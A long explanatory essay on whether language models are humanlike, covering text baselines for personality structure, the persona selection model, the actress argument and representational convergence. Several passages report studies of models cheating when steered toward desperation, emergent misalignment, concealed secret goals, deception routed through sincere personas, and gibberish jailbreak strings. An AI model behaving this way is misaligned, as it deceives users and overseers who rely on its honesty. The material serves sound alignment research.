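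The average size of the correlations between adjectives was 0.25 in DeBERTa and 0.09 in people. Cutler and Condon conclude that text gives a clearer signal than noisy ratings. They may be right, but comparing the two averages doesn't show it, because a correlation across the entries of a vector is not on the same scale as a correlation across people.

### What the text alone would give

DeBERTa is itself a neural network trained on a lot of human writing, so its results can't show whether the structure comes from the text or the model. A text baseline tries to separate the two by applying the same analysis to the text without the model under study. Suppose researchers collect a set of replies for each of three traits and count how often three words appear in each set.

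| Replies expressing | "help" | "share" | "schedule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| kindness | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| generosity | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| punctuality | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The cosine similarity of kindness and generosity is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / (√20 × √25), or 0.89. The similarity is 0.18 for kindness and punctuality, and 0.12 for generosity and punctuality. Word counts alone group the two warm traits together and separate them from punctuality, as people would. If a model given the same replies produced the same pattern, we would learn little about the model.

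With more traits, researchers can ask how well the model matches people once they hold the text constant. The partial correlation is

r(MH·T) = (r(MH) − r(MT) · r(HT)) / √((1 − r(MT)²) · (1 − r(HT)²))

where M, H and T are the similarities between traits in the model, in people and in the text. Here are two invented models that match people equally well.

| | Model and people | Text and people | Model and text | Model and people, text held constant |
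|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

For Model A, the numerator is 0.70 − 0.90 × 0.75, or only 0.025, so nearly all of its similarity to people is also in the text. Model B has a humanlike arrangement that the text measure doesn't account for. The two models would look the same in a study that reported only the first column.

How to interpret a baseline depends on which text it uses. If the structure is in the stories or replies that researchers gave the model during the experiment, almost any system that processes those words will show it, so the result may belong to the test. If the structure is in the pretraining text, the baseline shows only where the model could have learned it. Hollowell's baseline for emotions and Hsu and colleagues' control for similarity in meaning between questions both used text from the experiment.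 Geng and colleagues' synonym control is narrower, because words that are not synonyms can still occur in similar texts.

*The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, a set of unpublished project notes from August 2026, describes the most direct test on trained personality traits. The project trained 100 adapters, each on preferred and rejected replies for one of Goldberg's Big Five adjectives. Factor analysis of the weight changes gave a mean congruence with the Big Five of 0.750, and the same analysis of the training text alone gave 0.731. The similarity matrices for the weights and the text correlated at 0.911, and adapters for a second model gave a similar congruence (0.742). The adapters seem to have taken nearly all of their structure from the text. However, the text analysis relied on sentence vectors from a small neural network that had itself learned from human writing. A later unpublished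 draft from the same project, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), reports that steering a newer model along such factors changed the traits that a judge saw in its answers, so structure that comes from text can still affect what a model does.

No text baseline is neutral. Word counts miss most of a text's meaning, so controlling for them removes too little. A good embedding model may have learned the same human structure as the model under study, so controlling for it can remove too much. A careful study would report results with both baselines.

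### Labels, probes and lenient measures

Researchers can test whether their own categories shaped a result by changing those categories, for example by varying three traits instead of five in Suh and colleagues' stories. They can also compare rival schemes. If a model's traits fit the six factors of HEXACO at least as well as the Big Five, the fit is not evidence for five factors in particular. Shuffling the labels is a weaker check because it only rules out a match by chance.

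Probes need a different control. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training a probe on a control task, in which the labels are random. For the Big Five, a researcher could randomly assign each of 60 statements to one of five meaningless groups, then train the probe on some prompts containing the statements and test it on others. Suppose the probe identifies the real traits 95% of the time. If it also gets 90% on the random groups, it has probably learned to recognise each statement and remember its label. If it gets 30%, where guessing would get 20%, the activations make the real traits much easier to read than an arbitrary grouping.

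Hsu and colleagues' regression could have learned the human pattern from the students' answers, and random groups would not have shown whether it did. The obvious control is to train the same regression on the answers in the prompt, without the language model. If this regression's predictions reproduced the human pattern just as well, the activations would have added nothing.

A lenient measure can make a modest match look impressive. Grand and colleagues also checked how often word vectors and people agreed on which of two items had more of a property. The median agreement was 65%. Two raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and the researchers report that the vectors reached 90% of this upper limit. But guessing would match people 50% of the time, which is 68% of the limit. The vectors cover 15 of the 23 percentage points between guessing and human agreement, or about 65%.

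Congruence has a similar problem when traits are strongly good or bad, because a factor that measures only desirability will partly match each of them. Suppose a list has 20 adjectives for each of the five traits, and a model's only factor separates good adjectives from bad ones. Its loadings are 1 or −1 on all 100 adjectives, while a pure extraversion factor has loadings of 1 or −1 on 20 of them and 0 on the rest. If the desirable end of each trait gets the positive sign, the model's factor has a congruence of 20 / √(100 × 20), or about 0.45, with extraversion and with each of the other four traits. This makes the match in *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* less impressive, because its five factors had congruences of 0.41 to 0.68 with their closest Big Five traits.

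### The same doubt about people

Psychologists had this argument about people long before language models existed. In 1966 Frank Passini and Warren Norman asked students to rate others they had just met and had not talked to. The ratings gave nearly the same five factors as ratings by people who knew each other well. The students had almost no evidence about how these strangers' traits went together, so they must have relied heavily on their expectations. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, report that in 1965 Roy D'Andrade predicted the outcome of factor analyses almost perfectly from how similar the trait words were in meaning, without any ratings of people.

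D'Andrade and Richard Shweder developed this into the systematic distortion hypothesis. They argued that when people rate someone from memory, they fill in the gaps with traits that have similar meanings, whether or not the behaviours occurred together. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarise the evidence from seven studies. The pattern of correlations between behaviours in ratings from memory correlated 0.75 on average with the similarity of the words. The pattern in records made as the behaviour happened correlated only 0.26 with the similarity of the words, and about 0.25 with the pattern in ratings from memory.

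Romer and Revelle replied that the records were too crude. Observers usually assigned each act to the one category that fitted best. Someone who takes over a meeting is both dominant and extraverted, but a tick under "dominant" leaves "extraverted" at zero. If eight categories each occur once, any two correlate at −1/7, or about −0.14, even if they describe almost the same conduct.

To demonstrate this, they showed eight graduate students sentences about fictional people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Half the students picked one of eight traits for each sentence, and the other half rated each sentence on all eight. Everyone then rated the fictional people from memory. The table shows how well the resulting patterns of correlation between traits matched.

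| | Picked one trait | Rated all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate record and word similarity | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory and word similarity | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate record and memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The apparent distortion disappeared when students rated every trait from the start, which is good evidence that the method of recording can create the effect. But it is not evidence that real behaviour has the same structure as trait words, because the students read descriptions of people instead of observing behaviour. Those descriptions already contained trait adjectives, whose meanings could have shaped the immediate ratings too. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, defend a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which similarity of meaning affects ratings on trait adjectives but not on verbs that describe behaviour.

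A second reply is that different observers find the same structure. The five factors appear both in self-reports and in ratings by others, which McCrae and Costa consider one of the strongest arguments for them. In *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective* (2005), students in 50 cultures rated 11,985 people they knew well. The structure found in American self-reports reappeared clearly in most of the cultures and was recognisable in all. But everyone used versions of the same questionnaire, so translations that kept the meanings of the items could also have kept the structure.

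Leising and colleagues explain why adding raters solves only part of the problem. If Peter calls Tina punctual and Paula calls her reliable, both may be thinking of how often she arrives late, so their ratings will agree because the words overlap in meaning. Using separate raters does remove the effects of each rater's liking for the person and habits in using the scale, which matter a lot. In a 2012 analysis of 45 samples that Leising and colleagues describe, ratings of different traits correlated at 0.16 when they came from the same acquaintance, but at only 0.03 to 0.04 when they came from different people.

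Word meanings can explain why "punctual" goes with "reliable", but not why two observers independently call the same person punctual. That agreement requires people to differ in ways that others can see, and Shweder and D'Andrade never denied that they do. Cutler and Condon add that the lexical hypothesis predicts a similarity between the structure of words and the structure of ratings, because it holds that languages developed words for real differences between people. We therefore can't tell from the similarity alone whether the words reflect how people behave or the ratings reflect what the words mean.

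If shared word meanings shape how people rate personality traits, any system that has learned those meanings well should reproduce part of the pattern in the ratings. A match between a language model's ratings and human ones would then be less surprising. It is evidence that the model has learned how people think about personality, but much weaker evidence that the model has anything like a personality itself.

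### Learned from text, but still the model's

Structure found in text can also belong to a model. Someone who learned from novels that kind people tend to be generous really does have that expectation, and may act on it when deciding which neighbour to ask for a loan. Everything a base model knows comes from its training data, so a baseline built from all of that text could in principle explain away any ability, including grammar.

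A better standard is whether the model uses the structure. If it does, changing the structure should change the model's behaviour in the predicted way, and by more than a comparable arbitrary change would. The prompt also shouldn't already supply the answer. The emotion directions in Claude come close to meeting this standard. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model might show similar geometry, but steering Claude with the "desperate" direction made it cheat more often on tasks whose wording stayed the same.

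The evidence for broadly good and bad characters is at least as strong. Bad advice about cars doesn't mention robbing banks, so similarity between texts would hardly predict that a model trained on such advice would recommend robbery. Wang and colleagues used the "toxic persona" direction to produce and suppress such misalignment, whereas Vetter and colleagues' randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models learned from the same bad answers but became much less misaligned, so the content of those answers can't fully explain the misalignment.

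The evidence for the Big Five is weaker. *The Steerable Self* reports that adding trait activations to small Llama models shifted their personality in both directions, raising a judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with probe directions and removing trait directions did not work reliably. These experiments show that some directions can control a trait, but not that the model uses the arrangement of traits as a whole. Geng and colleagues did not test that for their 385 traits either, so the match they found with people is evidence only about what the model represents.

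## Why might predicting human text make a model humanlike, and why might it not?

Knowing what a person believes, feels and is like helps predict what they will write next. Training on human text should therefore give a model detailed representations of human minds, and an assistant built from the model is likely to use them. But a network could predict people well without itself working like a human mind.

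### The argument from prediction

The case for expecting humanlike models rests on four premises:

1. Text reflects the beliefs, feelings and traits of the people who wrote it.
2. A model can't predict such text well without inferring those beliefs, feelings and traits.
3. A model that infers them will represent them much as people do.
4. Post-training builds the assistant out of those representations instead of starting afresh.

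Text clearly reflects its writers, but incompletely. People often write to hide what they feel, and text seems to be a poor source of facts about colour and texture. Some training data, such as server logs, has no human author in any useful sense.

A predictor can do better by inferring the writer's mood, as an invented example shows. Half of all reviewers are cheerful and write "good" 90% of the time and "bad" otherwise, while the other half are gloomy and do the reverse. A predictor that ignores the reviewer gives each word a probability of 50%, so its average penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 per word. After one "good", there is a 90% chance that the reviewer is cheerful, so the chance that the next word is also "good" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Using this figure lowers the average penalty to 0.47. Knowing the reviewer's mood for certain would lower it to 0.33.

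But a predictor could also reach 82% by counting how often "good" follows "good", without representing mood. Counting stops working when the text gets longer, because twenty earlier words can form about a million sequences, too many to count each one reliably. The predictor needs only a running score that rises with every "good" and falls with every "bad". A network of limited size will therefore usually predict better if it tracks something like mood. Real models do infer such things. Suh and colleagues found that a base model's choice of adjectives revealed the traits of a story's author.

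The premise that models will represent these things as people do is much weaker. Training rewards accurate predictions, regardless of which arrangement of activations produces them. The measurements so far are mixed. Models group objects and separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions much as people do, but they match people less well on typicality and arousal. The premise is also ambiguous. It is fairly plausible if it means that traits people associate will have similar representations in the model, but the argument doesn't support the further claim that the model reasons about those traits in the same steps as people.

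Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that a model has a humanlike character, not that it is a humanlike predictor. A model has a humanlike character if the figure whose words it produces has beliefs, moods and traits that guide its conduct as a person's would. Hamlet is humanlike in this sense whether a person or a machine writes his lines. A model is a humanlike predictor if the network's way of getting from a text to the next token resembles human thought. In the example, the running score is high when the reviewer is cheerful, but nothing about the predictor is cheerful.

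### The persona selection model

The idea that language models produce characters dates back to at least 2022, when a writer using the name janus described models as simulators in an essay. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises two academic versions. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that models learn to represent the agents who produced a text, so a prompt in effect picks one of them. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a model in conversation as role-playing an agent that the prompt specifies. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a work of philosophy, describes how later experiments strengthened the idea and led to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues.

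They make four claims. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, including possible assistants that are helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training shifts this distribution towards characters who would give the answers it rewards. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and chance both affect which version of the assistant appears. Finally, the assistant's character largely determines what the finished system does, so people can predict the system's behaviour by asking what that character would do.

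Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach a model new things. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows the syntax for calling Anthropic's software tools, so the model has to learn during post-training that the assistant knows it. They don't claim that the assistant is the same in every context or that the model always stays in character.

The most direct evidence for the account comes from inside the models. Using sparse autoencoders, researchers have found features that are active both when the assistant is in some situation and when a story describes a person in a similar one:

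- In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for inner conflict is active when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when a fictional character does.
- In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's true thoughts is active when the assistant fails to reveal something it has information about, and in stories about people who conceal their feelings.
- In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for panic is active when someone threatens to shut the assistant down, and in descriptions of people panicking.

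Some features of this kind also affect behaviour. When researchers added features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm to a model's activations, the assistant became sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on the assistant that developers make from it, which suggests that post-training leaves most features in place. The axis that separates the assistant from other roles is also present in base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, steering one model away from the assistant end of this axis sometimes made it adopt human roles, but mostly made it write in a mystical, theatrical style.

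This evidence may overstate how much the assistant reuses features learned from human text. Marks and colleagues point out that these features may be easier for researchers to recognise than features that appear during post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find reused features even in a model that had learned many new ones. One study put new features at under 1% of the total, and many of them concern things specific to assistants, such as refusing requests.

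A 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues supports the account in a different way. They trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. The training contained no German replies to imitate, so the model must have used the stated fact about Pangolin to play the character.

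Marks and colleagues also cite assistants that describe themselves as human. When explaining why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". This is weak evidence, because people write about evolution that way, and a model could reproduce the phrasing without representing the assistant as human. In a stranger case, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why post-training would have rewarded that.

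Some of the characters in human text are not human. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories and essays about dangerous AI. The assistant can therefore take traits from fictional machines as well as from people, so it can resemble something in human text without resembling a human.

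### Unhumanlike mistakes

Models sometimes behave in ways that seem unlike any character. Models that solve much harder problems correctly have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then apologised and corrected itself. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Such strings seem unlikely to make a person more compliant.

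Marks and colleagues explain these cases as failures of portrayal. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C may write characters who say so too, without meaning to portray them as ignorant. Similarly, a model may "try" to produce a sensible assistant but lack the ability to do it well.

This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute. If humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for a character and unhumanlike behaviour counts as a clumsy performance of one, no behaviour counts against the account. We need an independent way to tell the character's traits from the network's limits. One possible test is whether the model makes the same mistake in every role. If it miscounts the letters in a word when playing a professor, a child and a pirate, the mistake probably comes from the network and not from the assistant's character.

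The explanation of emergent misalignment has a similar problem. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if the models had become careless instead of hostile, one could have said that the account predicted that too. The result with archaic bird names is better evidence, because it is hard to see how the account could have predicted a modern speaker. Predictions that researchers write down before the experiment would be better still.

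### Does anything besides the character have aims?

Even if the assistant is a humanlike character, something else in the network may also have aims, and the system could then behave in ways the character wouldn't. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this, including one named after the shoggoth, a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

| View | What has aims besides the assistant | Does understanding the assistant suffice? |
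|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing. The network runs the character as a simulation | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters, in a limited sense | Not always |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, who plays the assistant | Only if the actor stays in role |
| Narrative | Perhaps the story around the assistant, which may be heading somewhere bad | No |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, whose aims may be alien | No |

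Marks and colleagues illustrate the router view with an example. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, so the system would deceive its users without any of its characters being dishonest, and a search for dishonest characters inside the model would find none.

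Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most of a language model's aims to belong to the characters it plays. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already had. Second, a base model can already produce agents with many different goals, so training can probably adapt one of them more easily than it can build a new source of aims. They compare this to evolution, which made wings and flippers by modifying the same forelimb bones. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without human material, as it did in networks that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. We don't yet know how far longer post-training moves language models toward aims that don't belong to a character.

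A coin-flip experiment shows that post-trained models are not pure predictors. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides Claude Sonnet 4.5's task. Heads means calculating a probability with dice, and tails means working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model generally favoured the result that led to the task the assistant prefers, whereas its base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

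The outcome of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on the assistant's preferences, so those preferences have somehow influenced text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The cause could be a shoggoth that shares the assistant's preferences, a story in which things tend to go the assistant's way, or a character whose traits affect everything the network produces.

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar leak when models play other characters. They stopped 40 stories partway through, gave six models detailed descriptions of the characters, and had them play out the rest. At 3,846 decisions, they also checked what the model did without the character's description, when it had only the name, the location and factual memories. Another model placed each action on a five-step scale: giving way, holding, pressing on, openly opposing, and crossing a line by means such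 as force or deception.

In about three quarters of the decisions, the description already allowed the model's default action. The description demonstrably changed the strength of the action in fewer than one decision in five. When the model's default differed from what the character would have done, it was usually more cautious, and in about one decision in six the model held back by default where the character would have pressed ahead. The replayed stories were cooler and flatter than the originals, and only 7 of 240 ended with a character achieving a goal. The models answered interview questions in character from beginning to end, so they had not lost the information about their roles.

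These figures may understate how much the descriptions matter. When the researchers removed the description, the model still had the story so far, including everything the character had done, so it could have inferred much of the character from that. The caution also looks like a habit of the assistant, since a post-trained model with no description to follow tends to fall back on the assistant's behaviour. If so, the assistant's character was affecting how the model played the other character, and the experiment gives no sign of alien aims underneath.

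### The actress and the drunks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, think that learning to predict people need not make a model like them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She has to predict each individual drunk, just as a language model has to predict particular writers rather than an average one. She may get very good at acting drunk, but nobody would expect this to make her drunk.

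Their main reason is that being drunk would make her worse at predicting, because she would lose track of whether she was predicting Alice or Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would move her away from drunkenness. Likewise, a model that learns to predict reports of psychedelic experiences has to keep its own processing in order, or it might expect an English writer to switch to Chinese.

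They then consider why anyone would expect otherwise. People often predict others by putting themselves in the other person's place. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, I let part of myself be angry and see what I would do. This works because Alice and I have the same basic kind of brain. A language model begins training with nothing like a human brain, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it will find some other way to predict anger. They add that good reasoning about uncertain events usually tracks many possibilities at once instead of acting out one. The predictor in the reviewer example did this when it gave 90% to cheerful and 10% to gloomy, a state that doesn't correspond to any human mood.

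The argument convincingly shows that predicting a state doesn't require being in it, but for three reasons it is less convincing as grounds for expecting something very unhuman behind the character.

Drunkenness is a convenient example because it impairs prediction. Remembering what was said, planning a sentence, noticing what follows from a belief and many other human capacities don't impair it, so training shouldn't suppress them and might well produce something similar.

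The actress also had a mind before she took the job, including wishes unrelated to the bar. A network starts with random weights, so whatever lies behind its characters had to develop during training. The analogy assumes that there is a performer behind the characters but doesn't show that there is one.

Finally, a model may build a template during training even though it didn't start with one. Claude's emotion directions are arranged in much the same way for the speaker and for the other person in a conversation, so the network seems to represent different people's emotions in a common form. Post-training can then use that form for the assistant. The assistant's anger and Alice's would then have a similar basis in the model, though this still wouldn't make the network angry when Alice is.

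Yudkowsky and Soares hold that predicting humans is not a good enough reason to expect a machine to have anything like a human mental state, though they don't rule out that one could. They think anyone who claims that a model comes to resemble the humans it imitates needs a further argument.

### Similar answers, different processes

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the point beyond emotions. A process can predict something well without being built like it. For example, programmers can often tell what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine code the way a computer does.

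The essay also discusses a hypothetical model that aliens have trained on their own internet. If training on human text makes a model humanlike, this model should resemble the aliens. If it would have more in common with our models than with the aliens, then the design of the network and the task of prediction matter more than whose text the model is trained on. Nobody can run this experiment, but it shows that the argument from prediction depends on the data largely determining how a model produces text, as well as what text it produces.

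People often think models are humanlike because they make humanlike mistakes. The essay offers two other explanations for these mistakes. A model may be about as good at some task as a distracted person, and some questions have no right answer, such as what comes next in the record of a computer session that already contains an impossible result.

One reader of the essay replied that a model does the same sort of thing as a person making a snap judgement. The reader suggested giving a person and an untrained network the same artificial stream of data, as sounds for the person and tokens for the network, and checking whether later parts of the stream surprise them in the same places. This is a good test because the stream contains no human text, so if the surprises matched, the likeness would have to come from learning to predict rather than from human writing. The essay's author doubted that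 comparing errors could settle the matter without examining the mechanisms that produced them.

Another reader listed more than a dozen studies that compare language models with brain activity. The author answered that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, while the essay compares models with human thought as a whole. The restriction is fair, but in making it the author concedes that at least one part of a language model's work may be humanlike.

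### Do models learn as the cortex does?

Some people make a much stronger claim, that language models learn in essentially the same way as the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. They argue that both are general learners that approximate Bayesian inference, learn by predicting what comes next, and learn from much the same data, so they should end up with very similar internal models of the world.

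The trouble is that this reasoning would make any ideal predictor humanlike. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program a weight of

w = 2^(−L)

where L is the program's length in bits, and predicts the next piece of data by a weighted vote. A program of 10 bits counts four times as much as one of 12 bits. No real computer could run this method, but it meets all the conditions. It could have the same data as a person and the same goal of prediction, and it would do exact Bayesian inference instead of approximating it. Yet nobody thinks by taking a vote among all possible programs.

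A defender can reply that some of those programs would simulate the whole world, including the people who wrote the text, so the ideal predictor would contain human minds. This may be true, but the predictor would also simulate stars and oceans, and containing perfectly humanlike characters would not make the predictor itself humanlike.

A better reply is that brains and language models both have limited resources. An ideal predictor can consider everything, but a limited learner needs shortcuts, and perhaps only a few work well. This reply avoids the objection, but a shared goal and shared data are no longer enough to support the conclusion. The limits must also be similar enough to lead to the same shortcuts, and they differ in several ways. Models are trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and most learn without a body to maintain. We can only settle this by measuring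 what brains and models actually learn.

Defenders also describe training on text as a way of copying the brain, because a network trained on another network's output tends to become like that network. But text records only a small part of what a brain does, so a model trained on text has much less to copy than one trained on brain scans would. The LessWrong essay suggests that a model trained to predict brain scans might share features of the brain's own design.

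### What would tell a humanlike character from a humanlike predictor?

The two sides agree on more than their metaphors suggest. In its summary of the persona selection model, Anthropic writes that the underlying system "may or may not be human-like in its own right".

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that models can produce very humanlike behaviour, so much of the evidence doesn't help decide between the two sides. For example, steering Claude with the "desperate" direction makes it cheat more often. Both sides can accept that this is a character's emotion affecting that character's conduct.

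The two views differ on how an assistant will behave in unfamiliar situations. If Marks and colleagues are right that the character largely determines behaviour, an assistant that goes wrong should do so in recognisably human ways, out of something like ambition, paranoia or resentment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the character is a mask over something unlike a person, behaviour could depart from any humanlike character once circumstances differ enough from training. Ordinary conversations are a poor test of this because developers train assistants for them.

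Researchers can, however, test whether playing a role changes a model's internal representations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They used a probe that separates true statements from false ones, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then checked whether playing Darwin raised the scores of false claims that his contemporaries believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light.

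The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers with a deeper method called character training, in which the model learns to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, and then learns from the character's reflections on itself. They also tested a model with emergent misalignment, using false statements on other subjects, including denials of historical atrocities. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

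| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the false claim when challenged | Used it in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its probe scores hardly changed, as the actress argument predicts. The results of character training fit that argument less well, because the model defended the character's errors much more often and its probe scores rose somewhat further. The model and the character seem to become harder to separate as training goes deeper.

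The probe scores change only slightly, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The misaligned model's score comes from different statements, so its larger rise isn't directly comparable.

These results matter for the assistant because developers train it far more heavily than any historical role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that some post-trained models can recognise their own writing while base models cannot, and argues that the assistant is the nearest thing such a model has to a self. A base model can reasonably be compared to an actress who plays dozens of drunks. A finished assistant may be more like an actress who has played one part for years while someone adjusted her brain to suit it, and it is much less clear that she would stay unchanged.

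## Do different models, and brains, arrive at the same representations?

A model could resemble people for reasons that have little to do with copying them. Networks trained separately, some on text and others on photographs, group things in broadly similar ways, but the details of their groupings match much less closely. Language models can also predict human brain activity, but in several well-known datasets, simple features such as a word's position in its sentence account for most of their predictive success.

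### Three explanations of likeness

The simplest explanation is shared human text. People wrote what the model learned from, so predicting their writing pushes the model towards their concepts. A second explanation is the shared world. A network might group dogs with wolves, even without learning this from people, because dogs really are like wolves. The third is shared pressure. Any learner with limited memory may have to summarise its data in much the same way, just as octopuses and people separately evolved similar eyes because any eye has to focus light.

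| Explanation | Where likeness should appear | Where it should be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared human text | Between a language model and people | Between a language model and a network trained on recordings that nobody selected or described |
| Shared world | Between networks trained on different records of the same things, such as pictures and sounds | Between networks trained on records of unrelated worlds |
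| Shared pressure | Between networks with similar tasks and limits, even if their data are unrelated | Between networks with very different tasks or limits |

Most real experiments fall short of these tests. Even a vision network trained without text learns from photographs that people chose to take, and people photograph dogs far more often than gravel. Photographs also contain little information about whether kind people tend to be generous. Agreement between language and vision networks is therefore some evidence about concepts such as "dog", but almost none about personality traits.

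### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different data, objectives and designs are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things; on this view, a photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same object.

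To measure agreement, they found each item's k nearest neighbours in two networks and counted how many appeared on both lists. The score is

score = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

where n is the number of items and N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the two lists for item i. Suppose k is 3 and the item is a strawberry. A vision network might list a raspberry, a tomato and a fire engine, while a language model that reads the captions lists a raspberry, a banana and a jar of jam. They share one neighbour out of three, so the strawberry scores 0.33.

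Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they measured what fraction of the 10 nearest neighbours was the same in both models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision networks. The highest scores were about 0.16, far above the 0.01 expected by chance with 1,024 pictures but far below the maximum of 1. The researchers left open whether the scores fell short of 1 because of noise or because the models really do represent things differently.

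They proposed three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen as they grow. All three causes act on any learner, but the hypothesis also needs a shared world, because otherwise the networks would have nothing in common to converge on.

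Huh and colleagues also showed mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occurred close together from observations that did not. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of two observations a and b in such a network approaches, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If strawberries appear in 1% of scenes, cream in 2% and both in 0.1%, K is ln(0.001 / 0.0002), or 1.61. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same in pictures and text, so a network trained on either will arrive at 1.61.

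Real captions break this assumption because they leave things out, and some sentences, such as one reviewer's example, "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this, and found that more detailed captions raised agreement, as the argument predicts. They also noted that models converge partly because AI researchers often try to build humanlike systems and run them on the same kinds of hardware.

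### Does the convergence survive stricter tests?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways large networks can look alike by chance. Many similarity scores rise with the number of entries in each activation, even when the activations are random. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which makes a high best match more likely by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, whereas a 24-layer and a 48-layer network have 1,152.

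To correct the score, they shuffle the pairing between pictures and captions many times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and find the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The corrected score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), where s is the raw score, or zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision networks. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the networks' whole tables of similarities. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's quality dropped from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

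Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the neighbour result reflects agreement only on broad categories. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their nearest neighbours differ even though both are sensible.

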